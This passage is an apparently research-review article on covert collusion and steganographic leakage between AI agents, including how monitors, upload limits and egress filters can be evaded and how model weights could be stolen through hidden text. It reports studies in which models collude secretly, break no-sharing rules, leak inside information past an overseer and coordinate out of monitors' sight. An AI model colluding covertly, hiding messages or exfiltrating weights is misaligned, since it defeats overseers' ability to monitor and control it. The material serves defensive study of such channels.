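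It assumes that the customer can't close the channel completely. The customer can check only that the bill looks roughly plausible, so the service keeps some freedom in setting the amount. The only remaining guarantee is an upper limit on the leak, which is the capacity per message times the number of messages.

The service and the owner can also both reason, and they share much knowledge about the world, so they can make the same choice without talking. For example, two strangers who have to guess where to meet in a city might both go to the main station. Such an obvious choice is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

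Finally, the data must contain a fact that takes few bits to state but would do great damage if leaked, and both sides must recognise it as the one that matters. Schroeder de Witt's example is a credit score. Since the owner already knows what the signal will be about, the service only has to send the value.

Suppose a customer's credit file runs to 1,000 words, or about 12,000 bits by Shannon's estimate of the redundancy of English, and the customer's checks limit the leak to one bit per bill. Copying the file would take about 12,000 bills. A faulty program that leaked one bit at random might reveal part of a house number. A service that knew what lenders want would use the bit to reveal whether the customer is creditworthy, so the first bill would cause most of the harm. Both leaks stay within the limit, but the limit keeps the harm small only when the leaked bit is random.

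Schroeder de Witt argues that trained AI agents fit this description. Nobody can fully specify what a trained model will do, so nobody can certify that it has no hidden channel. Agents that learn to cooperate may settle on any of several equally good conventions, and an outsider can't predict which. Capable agents can also build channels that are very hard to detect.

The agents do more than compress data, because they choose which fact to keep and can choose the one that does the most damage. This choice is new, though Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that earlier theory already allowed for any kind of code.

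Another objection is that better models also make better monitors. Schroeder de Witt replies that better monitoring mainly reduces the number of leaked bits, and that this number no longer limits the harm. This reply is less convincing if a monitor catches the agents before they act, and the note leaves open whether operators could notice the effects in time. The argument also concerns the worst case, since it shows that a small leak can do great harm but doesn't establish how often agents would use one this way.

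### When a limit on bits does limit harm

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which restores the link between leaked bits and harm:

- The sender is not strategic, so it has no tendency to pick the most damaging fact.
- The sender and receiver share too little background to recognise the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact they could pick.

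The condition on capacity is hard to meet. If 5 percent of customers default on their loans, the verdict has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so a limit of one bit per bill is more than three times too high. The limit must also cover all messages about the same customer, because three bills with 0.1 bits each could together carry the whole verdict. In practice, the operator would have to bring the capacity close to zero, because even a channel just below the limit could carry most of the information in the verdict to the owner.

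Now suppose the harmful fact isn't obvious to both sides. If they share a list of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about a customer, the service can send the question's number, which takes about ten bits, followed by the one-bit answer. The message grows from one bit to about eleven, which is still small. Without a shared list, the service has to describe the fact in words, because the owner wouldn't know what a single bit refers to.

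Ordinary limits work much better when the harm is spread over many bits. A thief who learns ten bits of a 512-bit encryption key still faces 2⁵⁰² possibilities. Or suppose a hospital holds one sensitive yes-or-no fact about each of 100,000 patients, with both answers equally common. A leak of 1,000 bits could reveal the answer for about 1,000 patients. The limit would protect the other 99,000, but the agents could still expose a particular patient they had singled out.

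### What models do when collusion pays

Agents collude when they coordinate in ways that break the rules of the system they work in. Motwani and colleagues set out in 2024 why secrecy might pay. Suppose an agent's objective is J = g + h, where g measures success at the main task, such as investment returns, and h falls when an overseer catches the agent breaking the rules. If collusion raises g, and secrecy keeps h unchanged, then

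J(secret collusion) > J(no collusion)

The agents need not intend to deceive, since an objective that overlooks secret collusion is enough. Motwani and colleagues also rank no collusion above open collusion, but that ranking holds only if the penalty for open collusion exceeds the gain from it.

In the main case study, GPT-4 gave a user investment advice, knowing that an overseer was monitoring its output. Its system prompt contained inside information and several instructions not to share it. GPT-4 refused to reveal the information until the user supplied background knowledge that the overseer seemed to lack and that could serve as a private code, and then passed it on. The case is a qualitative demonstration in which a person supplied that background knowledge, so it doesn't show two agents starting to collude on their own.

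In a separate test, GPT-4 models coordinated undetected by the overseer about 26 percent of the time. Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the models of the time, but that the relevant abilities were improving rapidly.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew and colleagues, 2024) studied language models trained together. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that badly specified training rewards can lead to simple hidden messages, even if nobody prompts the models to hide anything. This supports the incentive argument more directly than the GPT-4 case does. Paraphrasing did not always stop the messages.

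Later experiments observed how agents used a private channel. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave groups of agents joint tasks, such as allocating software jobs or transferring hospital patients, and gave two agents in each group a channel that the others couldn't read. Most of the 19 models showed some collusion without being prompted to collude. In one mild published example, an agent privately tells another which task it is taking and suggests what the other should do, so some of this behaviour may be ordinary side conversation.

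### Agreeing on a code without contact

A one-bit signal conveys nothing if the receiver is as likely to reverse its meaning as to read it correctly. In *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a study from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) conclude that agreeing on an exact code without prior contact is now the main obstacle to covert communication between agents. Consistent with this, Motwani and colleagues (2024) found that two copies of GPT-4 chose the same simple code about 56 percent of the time and the same complex code about 16 percent of the time.

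Feedback can make it much easier for agents to settle on a code. Once both agents know which feature of the text carries a one-bit signal, they need only a single trial with a known outcome to learn what each value means. The agents in Dineen and colleagues' security games got this kind of feedback after every round and learned to signal without agreeing on a code beforehand.

Agents don't need a hidden code if they can find a place to leave open messages. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava et al., 2026) describes two such cases. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an internal package repository as a message board to organise a multi-day attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In May and June, agents had made about 17,000 edits to a public wiki, mainly to help one another with their tasks.

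To study how such meetings depend on the number of agents, Tan and colleagues gave copies of a model the same four-question quiz. For each question, half the copies had the answer in their private notes. The rules forbade them to share answers or use anyone else's. They could all write on a wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could find another's note only by guessing the exact title. Each answer was a random number from 4.0 to 12.0 with one decimal place, which gives 81 possible values, or 6.3 bits.

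The collusion rate was the share of missing answers that copies got right after reading another copy's page. Averaged over five models, it rose from 17 percent with two copies to 39 percent with 16 and 56 percent with 128. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13 percent for Qwen3-32B to 93 percent for Gemma 3 27B.

More copies make a meeting more likely. If each copy that knows the answer has a chance p of posting it under the title a reader tries, h such copies give the reader a chance of

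1 − (1 − p)^h

With p = 0.2, this is 20 percent for one copy and 83 percent for eight. The measured rate rose more slowly, probably because some readers try titles that nobody else thinks of and some models rarely post.

In tests with 16 copies, the rule against sharing lowered collusion in 8 of 14 models. Under the rule, Gemma 3 27B still colluded in 73 percent of cases and Qwen3-8B in 62 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 colluded 55 percent of the time without the rule and never with it. The newer Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 almost never colluded, with or without the rule.

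Groups that mixed Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B colluded less than the weighted average of the two models' separate rates, because the two models favoured different titles. This supports Schroeder de Witt's condition about shared background and suggests that an operator could make coordination harder by combining different models.

### Detecting collusion from behaviour

Nakamura and colleagues compare what a group of agents achieved with what it could have achieved. Let F be the group's score, x* the best set of actions (in practice, the result of a normal run), and x the actions after some agents have deviated together. Those agents count as collusive if

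F(x*) − F(x) ≥ Δ

for a chosen threshold Δ. A separate model reads the messages for signs of a plan. Nakamura and colleagues found that neither measure is enough alone. Agents often planned to collude in their messages but then chose harmless actions, which they call "collusion on paper", and agents can also harm the group without discussing it openly.

To use the score, an operator must know what honest agents would have achieved and rule out incompetence. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a case where this would be difficult. Agents from competing suppliers bid for contracts and secretly agree who will win each round, while each bid looks defensible by itself. With four suppliers, naming the winner takes two bits. If the agents settle on a fixed rotation, they need no further signals.

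### Detecting collusion from activations

Rose and colleagues looked for collusion in the agents' activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Their training data came from committees of four agents that voted on a decision. In half the runs, two members had secret instructions to steer the vote. A simple classifier learned to tell colluders from honest agents and gave each agent a score. One test for the whole group orders the scores from highest to lowest and computes

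S = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − (s₃ + s₄)/2

S is large when two agents stand out from the others. Another test uses only the highest score and works better when one agent stands out. None of the five tests was best for every model and task.

The table uses AUROC, the probability that a collusive run scores higher than a normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Task | Told to collude? | Result |
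|---|---|---|
| Committee votes on new subjects | Yes | AUROC 1.00 |
| Blackjack with hidden signals | Yes | AUROC 0.99–1.00 with the best test for each model |
| Other tasks, such as sabotaging code reviews | Yes | 38% caught at a 1% false-alarm rate (Llama 3.1 70B, best test) |
| Two agents checking each other's work | No | AUROC 0.49–0.73, depending on the test |

The method also worked on unfamiliar codes. In the blackjack games, one agent counted cards and signalled the count to another through ordinary table talk, using a new code in each of 20 runs. Claude Sonnet, which read the conversations after seeing examples from the training data, detected the signalling in only 11 runs.

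The detector was less accurate when the agents had a different kind of task. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations involved collusion, a detector that caught 38 percent of them with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would raise 38 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because this part of the test had only 36 normal runs.

The detector did worst when nobody had told the agents to collude. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a fault in the set-up kept them from sending enough text for a proper check. Rose and colleagues counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of the five tests did no better than chance. Reading the text would not have helped much, because the agents put their collusion into words in only two of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of these cases may have been poor judgement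 rather than collusion.

The method also requires access to the models' internals. As Ghanem points out, companies whose agents meet on a shared platform can't inspect one another's models.

### How bits add up over many short messages

Suppose a hidden signal is so weak that the receiver reads it correctly only 60 percent of the time. One message then carries about 0.03 bits. If the sender repeats the same signal in an odd number of messages, N, and the receiver goes with the majority, the receiver is right with probability

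Σ C(N, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(N−k), summed over all k greater than N/2

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N messages. With 25 messages, the probability is 85 percent. Each message can be very short, as long as it leaves room for the signal.

The monitor's evidence also adds up. Ghanem uses the inequality behind the square root law to show that a monitor with a false-alarm rate of α can detect at most a share

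α + √(ε/2)

of collusive cases, where ε is the divergence between normal and collusive messages. With ε = 0.005, the monitor can do at most 5 percentage points better than its false-alarm rate. Over 100 independent messages, ε grows to 0.5 and the maximum advantage to 50 points. A monitor that starts again with each session loses this benefit, so agents could escape it by spreading a signal over several sessions. Ghanem's case for this is theoretical and doesn't yet include measurements.

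Rose and colleagues describe a monitor that keeps a running score, although they have not yet tested it. The monitor starts the score at 1 and multiplies it by a new factor after each message. The factor averages at most 1 when there is no collusion and tends to be higher when there is. If the monitor raises an alarm once the score reaches 1/α, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, however many messages it checks. For example, a threshold of 100 keeps that probability to at most 1 percent.

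The next table assumes that collusion increases the total by 5 percent per message.

| Messages | Receiver reads the signal correctly | Monitor's total (alarm at 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.05 |
| 25 | 85% | 3.4 |
| 101 | 98% | 138 |

The monitor would raise the alarm after 95 messages. Sending a four-digit PIN at 0.03 bits per message would take more than 450, so the monitor would have time to stop it. But two agents choosing between plans could act with 85 percent confidence after 25 messages.

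## Whether length budgets limit what can leak

A length budget limits a leak only if the secret is large compared with all the text an attacker can collect. A password fits in a single 500-token answer, so capping answers at that length does not protect it. Capping the total data that leaves a data centre, however, can delay the theft of a large model by months.

### Secrets and budgets

The table shows how many answers it takes to send five secrets under limits of 50, 500 and 5,000 tokens per answer. At four characters per token, these limits are 0.2, 2 and 20 kilobytes. For hidden messages, the table uses Roger and Greenblatt's 2023 estimates of about 600 bits per kilobyte if the text arrives unchanged and about 3 bits per kilobyte if a weaker model paraphrases it.

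| Secret | How the sender conveys it | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no fact | Openly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Hidden | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Hidden, with paraphrasing | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 32-bit code | Openly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Hidden | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Hidden, with paraphrasing | 54 | 6 | 1 |
| 256-bit key | Openly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Hidden | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| | Hidden, with paraphrasing | 427 | 43 | 5 |
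| 7,000-token system prompt | Openly | 140 | 14 | 2 |
| | Hidden | 146 | 15 | 2 |
| | Hidden, with paraphrasing | 29,000 | 2,900 | 290 |
| 1 terabyte of model weights | Openly | 10 billion | 1 billion | 100 million |
| | Hidden | 67 billion | 6.7 billion | 670 million |
| | Hidden, with paraphrasing | 13 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 130 billion |

A 256-bit key takes only 43 characters in a compact encoding, so the model can write it out within 50 tokens. Hiding the key takes under half a kilobyte of text if the text is not paraphrased, and about 85 kilobytes if it is. The row for openly sent weights uses the vocabulary ceiling of 16.6 bits per token, and text written at that rate would be gibberish.

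The figures for the system prompt assume that it is about as predictable as a model's own answers, at 2.5 bits per token. Under that assumption, hiding the prompt takes hardly more text than copying it. This agrees with Norelli and Bronstein, who showed that one text can be hidden inside another of the same length.

Newer measurements without paraphrasing fall both above and below the 2023 estimate. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) compared schemes at 2 to 6 bits per token, or 500 to 1,500 bits per kilobyte. Pang and Bai's 2026 results for Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 are equivalent to 170 to 400 bits per kilobyte. Yan and Murawaki used nearly all the available entropy even for payloads of 8,192 bits, the size of 32 keys of 256 bits each, so long payloads don't lower the rate. But the 2025 study found that 5 to 10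 percent of 128-bit messages failed to arrive correctly when the receiver split the text into different tokens, so a careful sender would need some spare bits.

*Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026) reports a higher rate for paraphrased text than the 2023 estimate. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote sentences so that each suggested one of eight colours, which carries three bits. A second model named the right colour 95.7 percent of the time before paraphrasing and 54.8 percent after. Shportko converts these results to 39 bits per kilobyte before paraphrasing and 14 after. This overstates what gets through, because the conversion combines a success rate per sentence with a payload per kilobyte. Applied to single sentences, the same formula gives 2.6 bits before paraphrasing and 0.7 after, which suggests a rate nearer 10 bits per kilobyte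 for paraphrased text. At that rate, the key would need about 26 kilobytes instead of 85.

Some signals don't depend on the number of words. In Zhou and May's experiments, each step of a reasoning trace carried one bit through the kind of reasoning it used, for a total of 4.4 to 6.4 bits per trace. Making every step shorter would not change that total.

### Caps per response, per user and in total

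The most that an attacker can collect through hidden messages is

r × L × Q × N

bits, where r is the number of hidden bits per token, L the most tokens per answer, Q the number of answers per account and N the number of accounts. A cap per response limits only L. With paraphrasing and a cap of 500 tokens, the key takes 43 answers, which one person could request in an afternoon. Repeated questions defeat such a cap in the same way when the target is a system prompt.

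A cap per user limits L × Q, but not the number of accounts, N. At 5,000 tokens a day, one account can receive about 60 hidden bits after paraphrasing, so leaking the key takes five days. An attacker with five accounts needs only one day. The operator can make accounts harder to get, for example by checking identities.

Opening more accounts doesn't get around a cap on total output, but the cap has to leave room for every legitimate user. A service with a million users who each receive 5,000 tokens a day sends out 20 gigabytes of text. Even if paraphrased, that text could carry 60 million hidden bits a day, enough for more than 230,000 keys. The operator could not lower the cap far enough to protect one key without closing the service. But leaking one terabyte of model weights at 60 million bits a day would take about 365 years.

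### Stealing a model's weights

Volume limits work best for protecting model weights because the weights are so large. A thief also needs nearly all of them, and if the theft takes years, the model may be obsolete by the end. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt proposed upload limits, which restrict how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights. Anthropic has since adopted such limits.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model an attacker who has broken into such a server. The attacker hides the weights in ordinary answers and collects them through fake accounts. The theft takes

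T = M / (c × E × N × s)

days, where M is the size of the model, c the factor by which the attacker compresses it, E the output per account per day, N the number of accounts and s the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a chance p of noticing the attack on any one day, the attacker gets away with the whole model with probability (1 − p)^T.

Suppose the model is one terabyte and the attacker has a million accounts. Each account receives 5,000 words a day, Brown and colleagues' estimate for an average user of a text service. At 600 hidden bits per kilobyte, s is 7.5 percent. The table assumes a 1 percent chance of detection per day.

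| Compression of the weights | Days without paraphrasing | Chance of escaping detection | Days with paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0.7% | 100,000 |
| 16 times | 31 | 73% | 6,250 |
| 100 times | 5 | 95% | 1,000 |

Compression therefore matters as much as the upload limit. Operators often compress models two to four times to run them more cheaply, but their compressed models have to work straight away. A thief can compress a model much further and repair the damage with more training. Brown and colleagues reduced Qwen2-1.5B to 1.15 bits per parameter, trained it on another billion tokens, and lost only 1.6 percent in accuracy on a test of general knowledge. They call this sixteenfold compression, although going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is about fourteenfold.

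The evidence for compression of 100 times or more is weaker. Brown and colleagues found that the weights of Llama 3 70B changed very little when stored at 0.1 bits per parameter. They inferred from this that the model might still work, but did not report its performance. Images, speech and video would also help the thief, because they give each account far more data per day than text.

### Replaying answers with a fixed seed

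An upload limit can't be lower than the amount of text that customers need. Rinberg and colleagues' check repeats some of the computation on a trusted server, which reduces how much a tampered server can hide in that text. The system logs every input, output and seed, and the trusted server checks a random sample of the answers. It can process a finished answer in one pass, which is typically three to ten times faster than generating it.

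Since rounding differences change a few tokens even on an honest server, the check estimates for each token how likely it is that such differences would have produced it, and flags the token if the probability is too low. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to choose among the answers that pass, so the payload can't exceed

log₂(number of answers that pass)

bits. If two tokens would pass at ten positions of a 500-token answer and only one everywhere else, the limit is ten bits. The vocabulary ceiling for the same answer is about 8,300.

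At a false-positive rate of about 0.01 percent, the check left under 0.5 percent of the capacity with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paper uses this figure to estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one, assuming a terabyte of traffic a day.

The one-day baseline assumes that the attacker fills the whole output with weights, which even a crude filter for gibberish would catch. If the attacker instead hid 600 bits in each kilobyte of normal prose, the theft would take about 13 days without the check. Raising that to 200 days makes the theft roughly 15 times slower, rather than 200 times. Compressing the weights to a sixteenth of their size would help the attacker here too, cutting the 200 days to less than two weeks.

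The check is also much less effective at protecting short secrets. Half a percent of 8,300 bits is about 40 bits, enough to send a 32-bit code in a single 500-token answer. This is an upper limit, and a real attacker would probably get less through, but an operator who needs to protect a password can't rely on the check.

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the trusted server and the logs are secure and that the attacker has no side channel, such as the timing of answers. The attacker must also be unable to predict which answers the trusted server will check, or it could send the weights in the others. If an attacker controls 10,000 servers and each leaks a ten-thousandth of the weights, the theft may be over before anyone can respond. A limit on each server would not prevent this, just as a limit on each user does not stop an attacker with many accounts.

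The check can't detect a message carried by a model's normal behaviour. It would pass answers from the models that Meier and colleagues altered to leak secrets, as long as the trusted server ran the same altered weights. It would also pass an answer in which a manipulated model recites its system prompt. An upload limit avoids this weakness because it applies to all text, whatever its origin.

### Compressing the output

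An operator that can compress legitimate answers can set a lower upload limit without giving customers less text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to compress them.

The mildest compression method keeps the exact wording. Sender and receiver use the same language model to predict each token, and likely tokens take fewer bits to transmit. On real chatbot conversations, a general model reduced the text to 18 percent of its uncompressed size, and versions trained on particular topics reduced it to 9 percent. A message hidden in the wording would survive compression. But random-looking data hardly compresses, so an attacker who sent gibberish would use up the allowance quickly. The compressed size of ordinary text is close to its entropy, so a limit on compressed size lets an attacker leak little more than the entropy ceiling allows.

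The next method asks the model to shorten its answer before the text is compressed. On competition mathematics problems, this lowered the compressed size from 7.3 to 3.9 percent of the original. The rewritten text was about a quarter as long, but each character carried more information because the rewrite had removed predictable phrases. The space for hidden messages would therefore shrink proportionally less than the length.

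The most extreme method sends only ten bits per problem. A small model, Claude Haiku, drafts a solution and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. A larger model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises the draft. Opus can run its own copy of Haiku to reproduce the questions, so only its ten answers have to leave the protected system.

Rinberg and colleagues report that this closed 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. As a control, they had Haiku answer its own questions, to measure how much of the improvement came from Haiku checking its work. The table covers the problems that Opus could originally solve and Haiku couldn't, and gives the share solved after the questions.

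| Test | Haiku answers its own questions | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 6.5% | 7.9% |

In most of these tests, Opus's ten bits added little to what Haiku achieved alone. Opus could also see the correct solution when it answered, which it couldn't in normal use. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains. It is unknown whether the method works for advice or creative writing, because all the tests had answers that could be marked right or wrong.

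The ten-bit limit is a very strong defence against weight theft, since leaking a terabyte would take 800 billion problems. It would also slow the leak of a 256-bit key, which would take 26 problems. Rinberg and colleagues suggest reserving such strict limits for the most capable models and letting a weaker model write the text that users see. They also warn that an attacker could use the same methods to pack more stolen information into each bit.

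### Choosing from a fixed list

An operator can also restrict what the model may choose instead of how much it writes. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, considers an agent that can affect the outside world only through D permitted kinds of action. A program intercepts every request and either allows it or denies it, so an observer can see at most D + 1 outcomes. Each request can then leak at most

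log₂(D + 1)

bits, however cleverly the model phrases it, because later processing can't add information that the outcome doesn't contain. With ten permitted actions, the limit is about 3.5 bits, and a 256-bit key takes at least 74 requests. Eight requests can carry 27.7 bits, enough for two four-digit PINs.

The formula counts only the kind of action. If one of the ten actions is sending an email, the agent also chooses the address and the text, which can carry far more than 3.5 bits. The limit holds only if the operator restricts these details too. If each of the ten actions allowed a choice of 16 fixed messages, there would be 161 possible outcomes (160 permitted combinations and one denial), and the limit would be 7.3 bits per request.

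Restricted formats suit tasks such as sorting complaints into categories or approving payments, but they don't protect a fact that can be conveyed in one bit. Even an agent with a single permitted action can signal yes by taking it and no by doing nothing. That signal is enough for two agents to choose between two plans they already share.

### Measuring what still gets out

In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, also published in 2026, Metere describes a program that checks everything an agent sends. Metere assumes that an attacker already controls what the agent writes. The program removes invisible characters, replaces lookalike letters and puts the fields of structured data into a standard order. It can also replace synonyms and grammatical variants with one standard form, or have a language model rephrase the whole message.

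Metere built working tools to hide and recover data, ran the resulting messages through the monitor, and measured the residual capacity as the mutual information between the bits sent and the bits recovered. This is more accurate than a common shortcut of inferring capacity from the share of bits recovered correctly. In a small test, a receiver who only guesses will be right slightly more or less than half the time, and the shortcut then gives a small leak where none exists.

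By default, the monitor makes only changes that a reader would not notice. It records other suspicious features without changing them, to avoid damaging legitimate messages. The table shows part of the result.

| Hiding place | Capacity removed by default | Capacity removed with full enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, lookalike letters, order of fields | 100% | 100% |
| Spaces, punctuation, synonyms, encoded blocks | 0% | 100% |
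| Average over the text tests | 60.2% | 100% |

The zero residual capacity applies to the hiding tools that Metere tested, most of which were simple. For example, the synonym tool used word choices that the monitor's rules could standardise. Metere did not include the language-model paraphraser in these measurements, and the table of text results has no entry for message length, which the paper lists as a possible channel. Images were harder to clean. An agent can signal through a picture's overall brightness, which the monitor could only reduce to eight levels, or three bits per picture.

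For each destination, the monitor also keeps a bit budget that refills at a fixed rate. It estimates how many hidden bits a message might contain and deducts them. For a block of n encoded characters, for example, it deducts 6n bits. Once the budget is empty, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. But a well-hidden message looks like ordinary prose, so the monitor may deduct little or nothing for it. Deducting bits for every message based on its length would be safer. With paraphrasing in place, deducting 3 bits per kilobyte from a budget of 30 bits per day would allow ten kilobytes a day, or about 2,500 tokens. An attacker could still spread a hidden message over several destinations unless those destinations shared a budget.

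Metere acknowledges that one bit can always leak, because the agent can choose whether to send a message at all. Completely closing the timing channel required the monitor to release messages at a constant rate, which makes users wait. Rounding the sending times was less disruptive but left about a fifth of that channel's capacity.

### What shorter output costs

Reasoning traces take up much of a model's output, so they are an obvious target for a length budget. But when Zhou and May turned off reasoning altogether in three models, accuracy fell by 20 to 33 percentage points on difficult science questions and by 28 to 43 points on mathematics problems.

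Moderate shortening can cost much less, depending on how developers train for it. Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, compared two ways of training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write less. A method that rewarded it for hitting a target length lowered its accuracy on a set of competition problems by 13.8 points. Massoli and colleagues' own method charges for information instead of length. The price of a reasoning trace Z is

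C(Z) = −Σ log Q(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

where Q is the probability that a separate language model gives each token. Predictable tokens are cheap and surprising ones expensive, so the model has a reason to keep a surprising token only if it helps with the answer. A plain penalty on length is the special case in which every token costs the same. The information-based method shortened traces by about 24 percent and raised average accuracy by 1.5 points.

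This kind of penalty might also limit hidden messages, although Massoli and colleagues did not test that. With logarithms to base 2, the average penalty on a trace is at least the trace's entropy in bits. A model that kept the average penalty at 500 bits would therefore produce traces with at most 500 bits of entropy, however many tokens they contained.

Shorter traces could also make a model harder to supervise. Roger and Greenblatt warned in 2023 that penalising long answers in training might reward models for hiding their reasoning steps. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested the broader concern about supervision on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models with a fixed limit that cut off long answers, a target length stated in the prompt, or a reward for being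 shorter than other answers to the same question. Using three target lengths brought the total to 15 combinations of model and training.

To measure faithfulness, they asked other models to predict how the trained model would answer a related question, first without its reasoning trace and then with it. If a₀ is the accuracy without the trace and a₁ the accuracy with it, the score is

(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

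which is the share of prediction errors that the trace removes. The score fell in 11 of the 15 combinations. In Olmo3-7B, for example, training with target lengths shortened traces by about 70 percent and lowered the score from 38 to about 21 percent.

Scores fell mainly because the trained models had become less consistent, not because their traces were missing information. No explanation can predict an answer that changes from one attempt to the next. Across the 15 combinations, changes in the score correlated at 0.87 with changes in consistency and at 0.46 with changes in length. In a test about diabetes, Olmo3-7B's traces still named blood glucose as the main risk factor after training, but its answers no longer reliably followed it. Qwen3-8B's score, however, rose from 29.8 to 33.1 percent when the reward for relative shortness cut its traces by 65 percent.

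Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured monitorability, meaning whether a monitor that read only the trace could tell that something in the prompt had changed the answer. The prompts contained signs of the user's opinion, or a misleading remark such as a claim that most doctors would choose a particular diagnosis. The training mostly preserved monitorability, probably because a model can mention such an influence in one sentence. Monitorability declined in some cases of very heavy compression, depending on how much of the original trace was removed rather than how many tokens remained. The tests didn't cover hidden messages, so they don't show whether length penalties encourage them.

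Long traces can also hinder supervision. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that wordy traces make weaker models worse at overseeing stronger ones and are harder for people to follow. It therefore treats length, repetition and frequent changes of approach as signs of poor legibility. This matters to any operator who uses a weaker model to monitor a stronger one because they trust the weaker model more.

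How an operator applies a length limit may matter as much as the limit's size. The fixed limit in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiments put no pressure on answers already within it. It shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 42 percent and Olmo3-7B's by 29 percent without lowering either model's faithfulness score.
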